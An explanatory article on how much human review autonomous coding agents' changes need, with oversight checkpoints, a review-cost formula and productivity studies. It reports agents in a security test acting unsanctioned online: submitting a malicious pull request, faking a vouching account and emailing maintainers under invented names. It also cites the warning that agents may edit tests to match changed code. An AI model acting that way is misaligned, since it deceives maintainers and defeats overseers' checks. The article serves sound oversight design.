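# How Much Human Review Autonomous Coding Agents Should Receive

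## What coding agents do and where people can check their work

An autonomous coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and submits changes to software with little or no human input between steps. Older AI coding tools suggested the next line or function while a person typed, and the person accepted or rejected each suggestion. An agent takes a task in ordinary language, works for minutes or hours, and returns finished edits, often to several files. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot.

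One person can run many agents in parallel, and each writes code faster than anyone can read it. A team therefore has to decide which changes a person checks, how closely, and when. Checking takes working time, but so do the errors that nobody catches, and a few of those do much more serious harm.

The best measure of scale comes from GitHub, where a large part of the world's programmers keep their code. In its yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began as an agent's first draft, about six times the March count. (A pull request, or simply a change, is a bundle of code edits submitted for checking before it joins the main code.) Over the same six months, agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). An older figure of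 17 million a month still circulates, sometimes with the wrong date. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, date it to June 2026, but it fits March, because Wallstreetcn's *AI Agents Arrive, GitHub Is "Swamped"* (2026) was published in April and gave about 4 million for September 2025 and over 17 million for March 2026.

Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub's September count is a minimum, because it covers only the agents GitHub can detect. It counts pull requests whether or not they were merged, and it doesn't measure their quality. Agents' pull requests change more than one file somewhat more often than other pull requests do (87% against 79%), which if anything gives reviewers more to read.

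### One task from assignment to release

Suppose customers of an online shop complain that a discount code sometimes applies twice. An engineer describes the problem in two or three sentences and assigns it to an agent. The agent searches the repository (the project's files and their history), finds the code that computes prices, and edits it on a branch, a separate copy that customers don't use. It then runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software does what it should. If some fail, the agent reads the error messages and edits the code again, perhaps many times.

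Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, which shows the old and new code line by line (the "diff"), usually with a written description. In a post quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, lists the systems this triggers, including a check that the change can merge cleanly, the rules that protect the main branch, and GitHub Actions, which builds and tests the proposed code. A human reviewer then reads the diff and either asks for corrections or approves the change. Merging adds it to the main code. Companies then release the new version to users, some within minutes and others weeks later.

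Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, works roughly this way. Most changes to Willison's projects now arrive as pull requests from Claude Code or Codex. Willison uses each pull request to collect edits, revise them until the feature is complete, and record decisions before merging.

A few teams have stopped using pull requests. Zed, a company that makes a code editor, built a tool called Delta in which developers review an agent's work inside their conversation with the agent. By 16 September 2026, 33 people had committed 570 changes to Delta's own code that way. Treude and Baltes examined 50 documents about alternatives to pull requests and found no other proposed replacement that anyone reported using. They also point out that a review inside an agent conversation leaves no comments on a pull request, so a study that looks for such comments will classify the change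 as unreviewed.

### Five points at which a person can step in

A person can approve a coding agent's individual actions, approve its plan, review its change before merging, audit the change after merging, or respond once something has gone wrong. These interventions stop different kinds of harm, and more of one does not always make up for less of another.

People can approve single actions while the agent works. The team sets the agent to stop and ask before it runs certain commands, contacts outside systems or touches important data. No later check can prevent harm the agent does before it finishes the change. In July 2026, according to Willison, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran 122 attempts at two hacking exercises and found 19 instances in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent opened a GitHub account,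 offered a malicious pull request to a real project, created a second account to vouch for it, and emailed the maintainers under invented names. Someone spotted the malware and publicly warned against merging it, so scrutiny of the change worked for the project, but pre-merge review could not stop the emails, which had already been sent. The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary coding work.

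Approving an agent's actions one by one consumes attention. One task can involve hundreds of commands, and a person who sees each of them out of context will probably start to approve by reflex. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) proposes widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, while keeping a set of actions that always need approval. When a person rejects an action, the rejection must also block it. Jarmak calls this an effective gate and distinguishes it from advisory review, in which a person can record a rejection but the action remains possible. For some dangers, a technical restriction protects better than any approval. In a database incident that Jarmak discusses, the agent could reach both the live data and the recovery data, and a warning in its instructions would not have removed its ability to destroy both. Narrow permissions and backups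 the agent cannot reach are examples of loss limits, restrictions that cap the damage one change or action can do.

Approving a plan moves human effort to before the code is written. The person reads or writes a description of what the agent will do and how. This can prevent the agent from building the wrong thing, and it means reading a page instead of a thousand lines. It cannot prevent the agent from carrying out a sound plan badly, and the plan will lack any requirement that nobody thought of. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, describes an extreme user of this method, Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who works alone, runs 20 to 30 agents in parallel and has largely stopped reading their code. Chen writes detailed plans, lets the agents run for hours, relies on an automated gate before merging, and steps in when an agent gets stuck. Osmani thinks this is rational for Chen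 but dangerous to copy, because Chen has no large team or ten-year-old system to protect. There is little evidence either way. Six of the documents that Treude and Baltes collected proposed reviewing the agent's instructions, four of them in place of the code, but none of the measurements in the collection tested whether any such mechanism improves review.

By code review, most people mean reviewing a change before it is merged. This can keep a defect out of the main code, and so away from users and everyone who builds on that code. The defects a reviewer can catch depend on what they can see and infer from the diff. A human author can explain the reasoning behind a change, but Osmani observes that agent tools usually discard that reasoning once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct what the change was for. Osmani also warns that an agent may alter the software's behaviour and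 then alter the test to match, in which case a passing test proves very little. A defect that gets past these checks and into the main code is called an escaped defect. Review before merging also delays the change until somebody gets to it.

If people audit changes after merging, the changes don't have to wait for human review. They merge after passing automated checks, and people later read some or all of them. An audit cannot undo harm that has already reached users, but it shortens the detection delay, which is the time (or number of further changes) between an error entering the code and someone noticing it. If the team picks the audited changes at random, it also learns how often its agents are wrong, which it could not learn by reading only the changes that looked risky.

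Incident response begins when monitoring or a customer complaint reveals a failure. The team returns to the previous version, repairs the fault and looks for the cause. This stops further damage and may be enough for a visible, reversible failure. But it cannot recall leaked data or restore deleted records that have no backup, and it depends on someone noticing the failure. On 23 April 2026, a fault in GitHub's merging system began silently reverting earlier changes on the main branches of customers' projects. Brightmoor (2026) reports that GitHub took three and a half hours to detect the fault, and did so only because customers reported it. Brightmoor does not attribute the fault to an agent, but an error in an agent's change would be similarly hard to detect if the software kept running and no alarm went off.

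### What code review is for besides finding defects

Programmers reviewed each other's code long before agents existed, for several reasons. Treude and Baltes cite a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird in which finding defects was the main motivation and sharing knowledge was an added benefit. Treude and Baltes also describe the pull request as a record of why a change was made and who proposed and approved it.

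Code review spread knowledge partly by accident. Osmani points out that a senior engineer could once read code faster than a junior could write it, and that teams learned how their system fitted together by reading one another's work. When an agent replaces the human author, only the reviewer is left to understand the change. If the reviewer skims it, perhaps nobody does, and the team finds this out when the code fails at night and the engineer on duty has never seen it.

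Maintainability is how easily people or agents can change the code later. An agent may write a new function for a job that an existing function already does. Both functions work, so the tests pass and customers don't notice. But someone who later corrects one may not know about the other, and over years such duplicates make changes slower and riskier. A reviewer who knows the codebase can point out the duplication immediately.

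Accountability concerns who answers for a change, and large open-source projects have begun to write rules about it. The Linux kernel asks contributors to tag changes they made with AI tools. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, bans agents that act in its project spaces without human approval. A company similarly needs a named person who accepted the change and can deal with the consequences.

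Weighing the minutes spent on review against the minutes saved by catching defects accounts poorly for shared knowledge, duplicated code and accountability. Knowledge gained in review helps months later, in somebody else's work, and no event records the benefit. A duplicated function creates small amounts of extra work over years. The value of accountability depends on law and custom as much as on engineering. Leaving these out biases the calculation towards too little review, by an amount that varies with the team. As Osmani says, a single developer with no users has no need to spread knowledge through review. In a large company with an old codebase, that need may be a good part of the reason to review.

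However, these benefits do not require a person to read every change. Engineers can learn a system from a well-chosen fraction of its changes, or from a decision log (which Osmani recommends) where the agent records what it tried to do and what it ruled out. Approving a change after a ten-second glance makes someone accountable only on paper and teaches them nothing. These benefits are therefore a reason to read some changes carefully even where catching defects alone would not justify it, but a rather weak reason to read everything hurriedly.

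### A team with 1,000 changes a month

A team that runs a web service with paying customers might have agents that submit 1,000 changes a month through the usual sequence of tests, pull request, merge and release. That volume is unremarkable now, though it would have been large a few years ago. According to Osmani, Chen alone ships around 40 changes a day, or 1,000 in 25 days.

If people on this team spent half an hour reviewing each change, review would take 500 hours a month, the full working time of about three engineers. If they can spare only 100 hours, deciding how much review to do involves three separate choices.

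A team whose coding agent makes 1,000 changes has to decide which ones to check. It could read all of them or only a fifth (a sampling fraction of 0.2). If it reads a fifth, it could pick changes at random or by what would break if the change were wrong, reading payment code carefully and skipping a change to a button's colour.

Teams also have to decide how long each check lasts, because the same total review time can catch different errors depending on how it is divided. A hundred hours allows six minutes on each of 1,000 changes, or thirty minutes on each of 200. Six minutes may be enough to notice that an agent has edited a file it had no reason to touch, but is unlikely to be enough to work out that a discount applies twice when a customer reloads the page. Thirty minutes gives the reviewer a fair chance of finding the subtle error, but leaves 800 of the 1,000 changes unread.

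The remaining choice is whether to review a change before or after merging it. A thirty-minute review before the merge delays the change but keeps any defects the reviewer finds from reaching customers. If the review happens a week later, it delays nothing, but the defects are live for that week and other agents are writing code on top of them. The team can also combine the two, for instance by requiring a person to approve every change to the payment code before it merges and auditing a random sample of all other changes on Fridays.

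## The cost calculation for reviewing one change

How long a person should spend reviewing one change is the easiest part of the team's problem to put into a formula. Suppose the team reviews before merging, all its changes look equally risky before review, and it can express every cost in minutes of somebody's work.

Reading the change takes V minutes (the review time), whether or not it contains a defect. If the reviewer finds a defect, fixing it takes R minutes (the repair cost). A missed defect has a downstream cost of c minutes, which covers tracing and repairing the fault once it is live, plus whatever harm to customers the team is willing to convert into working time. c must exceed R, since otherwise the team would gain nothing by catching defects.

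Let q be the agent's error rate, the share of its changes that contain a defect that matters, and let s(V) be the chance that V minutes of review will find a defect that is there. The expected cost of one change is then

cost(V) = V + q × s(V) × R + q × (1 − s(V)) × c

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, builds on the same formula to work out when AI assistance really saves time. (Lijo, an independent researcher, also counts the minutes spent giving the AI its task and waiting for the result, which don't affect how long to review.)

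To illustrate with round figures, the team with 1,000 changes a month might have an error rate of 5%, a repair time of 30 minutes per defect and a downstream loss of 3,030 minutes, or about 50 hours, per defect. Fifty changes a month would then contain a defect, and without review the team would lose 2,525 hours a month to them. The amount of that time review can save depends on how quickly reviewers find defects.

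### How detection grows with time

The usual formula for s(V) comes from hunting submarines. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces the subject to a US Navy research group in the Second World War, in which the mathematician Bernard Koopman and colleagues studied how to search the sea efficiently. Philip Morse, who directed the group, later gave a plain derivation of Koopman's law. The eye searches in short glimpses, several a second. If each glimpse has the same small chance g of catching the target, independently of the others, then n glimpses all miss it with probability (1 − g)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−gn). Glimpses come at a steady rate, so in terms of time

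s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ, the search time, is the average number of minutes a reviewer needs to find a defect that is there. After κ minutes the reviewer has found 63% of such defects, after 2κ 86%, and after 3κ 95%. Each further stretch of κ minutes catches 63% of whatever is left, which is less and less.

Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, reports that the law holds approximately for a person looking for one book in a large, unsorted bookcase, at an effective rate of 100 to 200 books a minute. The searcher keeps stopping to look at the wrong books. These false alarms slow the search but don't seem to change the shape of the curve. Code reviewers also stop to check suspicious lines that turn out to be fine, so κ has to include that time.

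### The break-even error rate

One more minute of review costs a minute. It saves c − R minutes if it turns up a defect that would otherwise have escaped. After V minutes, the chance that the change still contains an unfound defect is q × e^(−V/κ), and the next minute finds such a defect with probability of about 1/κ. Looking further therefore pays as long as

q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ > 1

The reviewer should stop when the two sides are equal. Solving for V gives the best review time:

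V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

The break-even error rate is q†. If the agent's error rate is below q†, even the first minute of review costs more than it saves, so V* is zero.

With a search time of 15 minutes, the example team's break-even rate is 15/3,000, or 0.5%. Its agents are wrong at ten times that rate, so the best review time is 15 × ln 10, or about 34.5 minutes. The monthly costs for various review times are as follows.

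| Minutes per change | Defects that escape | Hours of review | Hours spent on defects, found or missed | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 2,525 | 2,525 |
| 6 | 34 | 100 | 1,701 | 1,801 |
| 15 | 18 | 250 | 945 | 1,195 |
| 30 | 7 | 500 | 363 | 863 |
| 34.5 | 5 | 576 | 275 | 851 |
| 60 | 1 | 1,000 | 71 | 1,071 |

The total hardly changes near the best value, so half an hour per change does almost as well as 34.5 minutes. But if the team has only 100 hours for review and spends six minutes on each change, the next hour of review would save nearly seven hours of later work. The 100-hour limit may be unavoidable for other reasons, but on these figures it creates more later work than it saves in review.

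### Better agents and easier checking

Lijo uses the formula to show that when a reviewer stops at the best time, the probability that a defect remains unfound is q × e^(−V*/κ), which equals q†. This probability does not depend on the agent's error rate, so as long as that rate stays above break-even, a better agent shortens review but does not reduce the number of escaped defects.

In the example, five defects a month escape when the agent's error rate is 5% and the reviewer spends 34.5 minutes on each change. If the error rate falls to 1%, the best review time falls to about 10 minutes, and five defects still escape. At 0.5%, the team should stop reviewing, and five still escape. The number stays the same because each minute of review finds fewer defects when they are rarer, so a cost-minimising reviewer stops sooner. It falls only once the error rate drops below 0.5%.

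Lowering the agent's error rate from 5% to 1% still cuts the monthly total from 851 hours to 428. A team that kept its 34.5-minute reviews out of habit would see its quality improve with the better agent, with only one defect escaping a month, but its total would be about 631 hours. The result therefore describes teams that adjust their reviews to minimise total hours.

Making defects easier to find reduces the number that escape, because the break-even rate q† depends on the search time κ. If clearer descriptions and smaller changes halved the search time to 7.5 minutes, the break-even rate would also halve, as would the number of escaped defects, to between two and three a month. The total would fall to about 524 hours. Halving the agent's error rate instead would reduce the total only to 665 hours, and five defects a month would still escape. However, easier checking lengthens reviews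 when the error rate is less than about 2.7 times the break-even rate, because more searching becomes worthwhile.

Lijo has not tested the prediction about easier checking, but some evidence suggests that people respond in the direction it predicts. Jarmak cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more in checking an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

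Some field data on escaped defects loosely fit the model. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) compared AI-generated and human-written changes through review and use. The AI-generated changes had about 1.3 times as many build failures and drew 1.92 times as many review comments that the author had to resolve before submission, yet developers reverted them less often afterwards. Extra scrutiny apparently more than made up for the extra errors. The model predicts that equal numbers of defects escape from both kinds of change, but it would predict fewer from AI-generated changes if reviewers were overcautious about them. In the survey *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 50.9% of the respondents who answered for both kinds of code said they applied stricter scrutiny to AI-written changes. This evidence is only suggestive, because reverts reflect only the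 defects that somebody notices fairly soon, and people may give AI different tasks from the ones they keep.

### Misjudging the agent

The calculation needs an error rate, and reviewers often have only an impression. Suppose a reviewer thinks the agent makes m times fewer errors than it does. According to Lijo's derivation, the review becomes κ ln m minutes shorter, m times as many defects escape, and the expected loss per change is

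κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

This holds as long as the reviewer still checks something. Overestimating the agent tenfold loses 6.7κ minutes per change. The formula also covers underestimates, where m is below 1. Underestimating the agent tenfold loses only 1.4κ minutes.

In the example, the true error rate is 5%. A reviewer who believes it is 0.5% will not review at all, which loses 100 minutes per change, or 1,674 hours a month. A reviewer who believes it is 50% will spend 69 minutes on every change, but this loses only 21 minutes per change, or 351 hours a month.

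The asymmetry arises because a well-judged review leaves little to gain from further caution. At the best stopping time, the avoidable loss from escaped defects is exactly κ, here 15 minutes per change. Extra caution can recover at most those 15 minutes, while overconfidence multiplies the loss. Small misjudgements matter little in either direction. Overestimating by a factor of two loses 4.6 minutes, and underestimating by the same factor loses 2.9. A team therefore needs only a rough idea of how often its agents fail, such as whether it is one time in ten or one in a hundred.

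Overconfidence also looks efficient when only review time is counted. The overconfident reviewer in the example saves 576 hours of review a month, but the losses appear later in other people's work. Lijo's title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

The exact losses depend on Koopman's law, but Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a reviewer who believes the error rate is lower spends the same time or less on review and lets through at least as many defects.

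### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers, using financial briefs rather than code. Each brief was one page long and had nine figures taken from three companies' quarterly reports. Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs and had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, check them. The model could look up one line of a company's statement at a time. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines (27 minutes) was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

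When the instructions gave the true error rate, checking increased with that rate, as predicted. The increase came from a switch between no lookups and a full check, rather than from gradually longer reviews. At an error rate of 2%, three in four reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, just over half covered every line, and from 10% up, all of them did. Overall, 96% of reviews involved either no lookups or all nine. Partial checks would have helped, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

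In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figures remained. Using the stated time values, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. Lijo then added a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified, but it hardly helped. In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

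This is fairly good evidence that an understated error rate makes this model check too little, which matters to a team that describes its coding agent to an AI reviewer as highly reliable. The experiment is weak evidence for the rest of the theory. Lijo used one reviewer model, wrote the costs into its instructions, and planted the errors. Nine lookups caught every planted error, so the experiment could not test whether escapes stay constant as the agent improves. It also provides no direct evidence about people, or about code, where a reviewer can read every line and still miss the problem.

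### Testing the assumptions

Koopman's law models reviewing as a series of random glimpses, but reading code differs from this in several ways. One is that a careful reader goes through a diff in order. Morse compares random search with a perfectly regular sweep that recognises the target on sight, and finds that the sweep is certain to succeed in the time random search needs to reach a 63% chance of success. The best policy for such a sweep is all or nothing, because every minute until the end is equally productive. Lijo's AI reviewers, with nine lines to look up, were close to doing such a sweep, which makes their behaviour more sensible than it first appears.

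Defects also differ in difficulty. If half of them take 5 minutes to find on average and half take 25, the overall average is still 15, but reviewers tend to find the easy ones early, so most of those left are hard. Richardson mentions that search theorists studied curves of this kind for cases where they didn't know how well their sensors worked. With this mixture, improving the example team's agent from a 5% error rate to 1% does reduce escaped defects, from about eight a month to between four and five.

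Escapes can rise when the agent improves if a reviewer has to understand a change before finding anything in it. Lijo tried a slow-starting curve of this kind (a Weibull curve with shape 2) and found that the escape rate was no longer constant. With this curve and a scale of 15 minutes, escapes in the example rise from about 1.3 a month to 2 when the agent improves. The constant escape rate therefore depends on the exponential curve, and a team should not count on it. A better agent still gives a cost-minimising team a reason to review less, which offsets some or all of the gain in quality.

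The shape of the curve also affects how best to spend 100 hours of review. Under Koopman's exponential law, spending six minutes on each of 1,000 similar changes finds about 16 of the 50 defects, while spending thirty minutes on each of 200 finds 9. With the slow-starting curve, the short reviews find only 7 and the long ones 10. If the changes differ, the team also has to choose which ones to spend the hours on. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered the exponential curve fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for some other uses. He gave a method that works for any curve, though a team would have to measure its own curve for code review.

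The assumption of at most one defect per change is less serious. Software engineers have used a formula of the same form since 1980, when Okumoto and Goel derived it to decide when to stop testing a program and release it. Nagaraju and Fiondella's *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model* restates Okumoto and Goel's version, in which the expected number of faults, which may be in the hundreds, replaces q. The review formula likewise works for changes with several defects if the reviewer finds them independently and each costs about the same, but it assumes that the reviewer reads for the full V minutes. Lijo also considered a reviewer who stops at the first defect, and found that escapes then rise slightly as the agent improves.

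The inputs are estimates, which is a harder problem. Nagaraju and Fiondella applied the release rule to a record of 397 software faults, updating their estimates as testing went on. Releasing the program when the rule first recommended it would have cost 21% more than releasing it on the best possible date, because the early data made testing look finished too soon. Waiting for another 20 rounds of estimates cut the excess to about 5%. This result comes from one data set with invented prices, but a team that relaxes its reviews after the first encouraging month runs the same risk. The team would need to audit many changes to show that an agent's error rate is below break-even.

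A single average for q can also hide variation between changes. In *The Checking Problem* by Ahuja (2026), which covers document work in financial services, people had to check all the output of tools that gave no confidence level. When the tools had to cite their sources and state a confidence for each item, people could leave about half the output unchecked. The remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Coding agents may or may not allow a similar reduction in checking.

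Search time can also change, for example when reviewers tire or a test tool they rely on breaks unnoticed. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a cheap check that may have become unreliable without anyone knowing. Under certain conditions, it is best to switch to a more expensive, more robust check once a breakdown seems likely enough. If even the robust check costs more than it saves, it is best not to check. The paper tests this only on simulated data.

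The downstream cost, c, is probably the most influential input, and Lijo does not try to measure it. If c is 303 minutes for the example team instead of 3,030, the break-even rate rises to 5.5% and the team should not review at all. If c is 30,030 minutes, the best review takes 69 minutes. A team can partly avoid the problem by calculating how large c must be before any review is worthwhile, which is R + κ/q. Here that is 330 minutes, so the team should review if an escaped defect loses it more than five and a half hours on average, and most teams can probably judge whether it does. The average may be misleading, though, if a few defects cause enormous losses.

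### When the reviewer does not bear the loss

The calculation so far assumes that the person who decides how long to review a change also bears the consequences of any defect they miss. In a company, those consequences usually fall on others. The reviewer gives up part of an afternoon, while a missed defect mostly harms customers, the engineer on duty that night, and the firm.

Suppose the example team's reviewers feel only a fifth of the downstream cost, 606 minutes out of 3,030. Their private break-even rate is 2.6%, so they spend about 10 minutes on each change and let 26 defects through a month instead of 5. The monthly total is about 1,490 hours. Reviewers who feel only a tenth of the cost have a private break-even rate of 5.5% and do no reviewing at all, even if they know the agent's error rate.

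*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a broader version of this conflict. In its model, a worker first decides whether to do a task personally or hand it to an AI, and then how much effort to put into checking the result. The worker weighs the personal gain from success and loss from failure against all the effort involved. The institution has more at stake in the outcome and counts only part of the worker's effort in its own calculation. The worker ends up doing the work by hand, delegating and checking, or delegating without checking.

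An example with the paper's illustrative numbers shows how a worker moves between them. The worker succeeds 75% of the time, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Doing the task by hand takes 1 unit of effort, and the worker is too poor at checking for it to be worth trying. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating saves the worker that unit of effort but loses 1.4 units through the lower success rate, so the worker does the task by hand. If a better AI succeeds 70% of the time, the loss is only 0.7 units, so the worker delegates everything. The improvement in the AI therefore lowers the success rate from 75% to 70%. The institution loses 1.3 units as a result and values the effort saved at only 0.3 units.

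Somewhere between 65% and 70%, this worker switches abruptly from never delegating to always delegating. The benefit of delegating is proportional to the share of work delegated, so if delegating some of the work benefits the worker, delegating all of it benefits the worker most. A manager who sees no ill effects from several small improvements in an AI therefore cannot assume that the next one will be harmless.

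This applies most directly to engineers who are still choosing between writing code and delegating it. A team that has given all its coding to agents is already past that jump. In the basic version of the model, its checking then declines smoothly to zero as checking becomes less worthwhile. Huang and colleagues also show that the jumps become more gradual when delegation has its own rising cost or when tasks vary in difficulty. Real engineers handle both easy and hard tasks, so the change would probably appear first on one kind of task.

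The paper applies the model to one clinician's X-ray readings. Working alone, the clinician was right on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone did this in 14 cases, and the clinician using the AI did it in 15, taking about a third less time than when working alone. Under the model, these figures imply that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. One clinician and a difference of two cases are not enough to confirm the theory, and the paper does not claim that they are.

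In the model, one remedy is to reward workers for checking where the institution can observe it. This makes more of them check and shrinks the range of abilities for which AI lowers quality. Checking is hard to observe in code review, because an approval looks the same after ten seconds as after half an hour. Raising the reward for success has mixed effects in the model, and training people to check well is usually a cheaper way to meet the institution's standard than training them to do the task faster. Tight limits on working time make matters worse, because they can leave workers no time to check carefully or do the work by hand, only to delegate without checking.

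## What review costs, and what productivity studies show

The cost formula treats a minute of review as one minute of somebody's work. The true price is often higher. The reviewer may earn more than the people who repair defects, or have more useful things to do, and every review also holds up the changes waiting behind it. If a minute of review costs as much as p ordinary working minutes, the break-even error rate becomes

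q† = p × κ/(c − R)

For the example team with 1,000 changes a month, p = 2 raises the break-even rate from 0.5% to 1%. The best review length then falls from 34.5 minutes to about 24, and the number of defects that escape each month rises from five to ten.

### Wages and lost work

Reviewers' pay affects how much review is worthwhile less than one might expect. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) gives two hourly rates that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, paid experienced open-source developers for taking part in experiments: $150 at first and $50 later. At those rates, a half-hour review costs $25 to $75, and the example team's 500 hours of review a month cost $25,000 to $75,000. But higher pay also makes missed defects more expensive to trace and repair, which offsets much of the effect of the higher review cost.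 Pay changes how much review is worthwhile mainly where reviewers earn more than the people who fix the defects they miss, or where most of the harm falls on customers and so doesn't rise with wages.

The best recent source on hours spent reviewing code is *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* by Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026). They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August 2026. The median respondent reviewed code for 6 to 10 hours a week, or 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week. For 28% of respondents, review affected their other responsibilities at least half the time. When asked if review had become more draining since AI-assisted coding arrived, 56% agreed and 24% disagreed. Only 9% of those invited took part, and people who struggle with review may have been more willing to answer.

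The value of the time lost to review depends on how the reviewer would have spent it. If an agent now writes the code that the reviewer used to write, losing an hour of coding matters less than it once did, but time for design or talking to customers is as valuable as before.

The person who submits a change bears little of the burden of reviewing it. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% said authors were unable to explain their own changes more often than before, while 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee described trying to coach an author's agent through review comments while the author only relayed messages. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have a similar complaint. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of respondents regarded low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers as at least a minor issue, and 25.9% called them a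 major problem. People will submit more changes than reviewers want when a change takes almost no effort to submit but half an hour to read.

Review time also limits how much an agent can speed up a job, however fast it writes. Lijo gives the maximum speed-up as H/(P + L + V), where H is the number of minutes the task takes by hand, and P, L and V are the minutes a person using AI spends describing it, waiting and checking the result. A three-hour task that takes 5 minutes to describe and 30 to check can be done at most about five times faster, even if the agent finishes instantly and makes no mistakes. OpenAI announced in 2025 that leading models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo calculates that review time alone limited the speed-up from GPT-5, one of that year's models, to 3.6 times.

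### How waiting grows with the workload

Finished changes also have to wait for a reviewer, and the wait grows much faster than the workload. Let ρ be the reviewer's utilisation, the share of available review time that reviews take up. In the simplest model in queueing theory, one reviewer takes changes in order, they arrive at random, and some reviews take much longer than others. Then

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × average review time

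Suppose an engineer reviews code for four hours a day, five days a week, and spends half an hour on each change. With 32 changes a week, the engineer is busy for 16 of the 20 hours, a utilisation of 80%, and the average change waits four times the length of a review, or two hours. With 38 changes, utilisation is 95% and the average wait is 19 times the length of a review, or nine and a half hours. Measured in days of four review hours, the six extra changes increase the average wait from half a day to more than two days.

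A backlog shrinks only in the reviewer's spare time. At 80% the engineer has four spare hours a week to recover from a bad Monday. At 95% there is one spare hour, and the next bad day usually comes before the backlog from the last one is cleared. Above 100% the backlog grows until somebody shortens the reviews, adds a reviewer or stops submitting changes. A one-fifth increase in the number of changes is small compared with the growth in agents' pull requests on GitHub during 2026.

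Real queues differ from the model. If every review took exactly half an hour, the average wait would be half as long as in the model. Waits are longer when agents submit ten changes at once. They are much shorter when several reviewers share one queue, but only if any of them can review any change. In most codebases, only a few people know each part.

The delay from review should count against it. While a change waits, other people edit the same files, the author forgets the details, and customers go without the improvement. In Newman and colleagues' study, one interviewee's team had several open pull requests that depended on one another, so nobody could tell what merging any of them would do.

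The average time to approval, including both the wait and the review, is V/(1 − ρ). Since utilisation ρ rises with V, adding one minute to every review adds 1/(1 − ρ)² minutes to this average, which is 25 minutes at 80% utilisation and 400 at 95%. As a guess, suppose the team loses one minute of work for every 100 minutes a change remains unapproved. Counting the reviewer's own minute, each extra minute of review then uses p = 1.25 minutes of the team's time at 80% utilisation and p = 5 at 95%.

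If 34.5-minute reviews keep each of the example team's reviewers busy 95% of the time, it is worth shortening the reviews, but only to about 30 minutes. That lowers utilisation to 83% and cuts the average time to approval from 11.5 hours of reviewing time to about 3, after which further cuts gain little. Even if delay costs ten times as much, the best review still lasts more than 24 minutes. On these figures, a crowded queue justifies shortening reviews or adding reviewers, but it doesn't come close to justifying no review.

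### Firms before and after they adopted agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), provides the most direct evidence on whether agents crowd the review queue. Its data come from Jellyfish, a company that sells analysis of engineering teams' activity. They combine code activity on services such as GitHub with tasks in Jira (a widely used tracker), calendar entries and records of AI use, so Chen and Stratton can follow work from the first edit to the finished feature.

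Because firms adopted agents at different times, Chen and Stratton can compare the change in a firm's output after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, is fair only if output at the two groups would have changed similarly without adoption. They argue that it would have, because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption by very different amounts, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with a firm's growth.

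Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November 2026, and the estimates changed considerably. The November figures here come from *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) by Woodruff, who writes about simplicity in software. The podcast Software Architektur im Stream gives the same sample size in *Produktivität mit KI* (2026).

| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
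|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 718 | 655 |
| Data run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |

A resolved issue is a finished piece of work that the firm has put into use, so it is the closest of these measures to real output. In August, Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in resolved issues, and their data ruled out a rise of more than 12%. The November estimate is slightly above that limit. Five more months of data, with better agents and more practice in using them, could explain the change, as could the different set of firms. In either case, the November estimates have finished work rising a little more than a third as much as pull requests, so the claim that agents produce more code but no more finished work is out of date.

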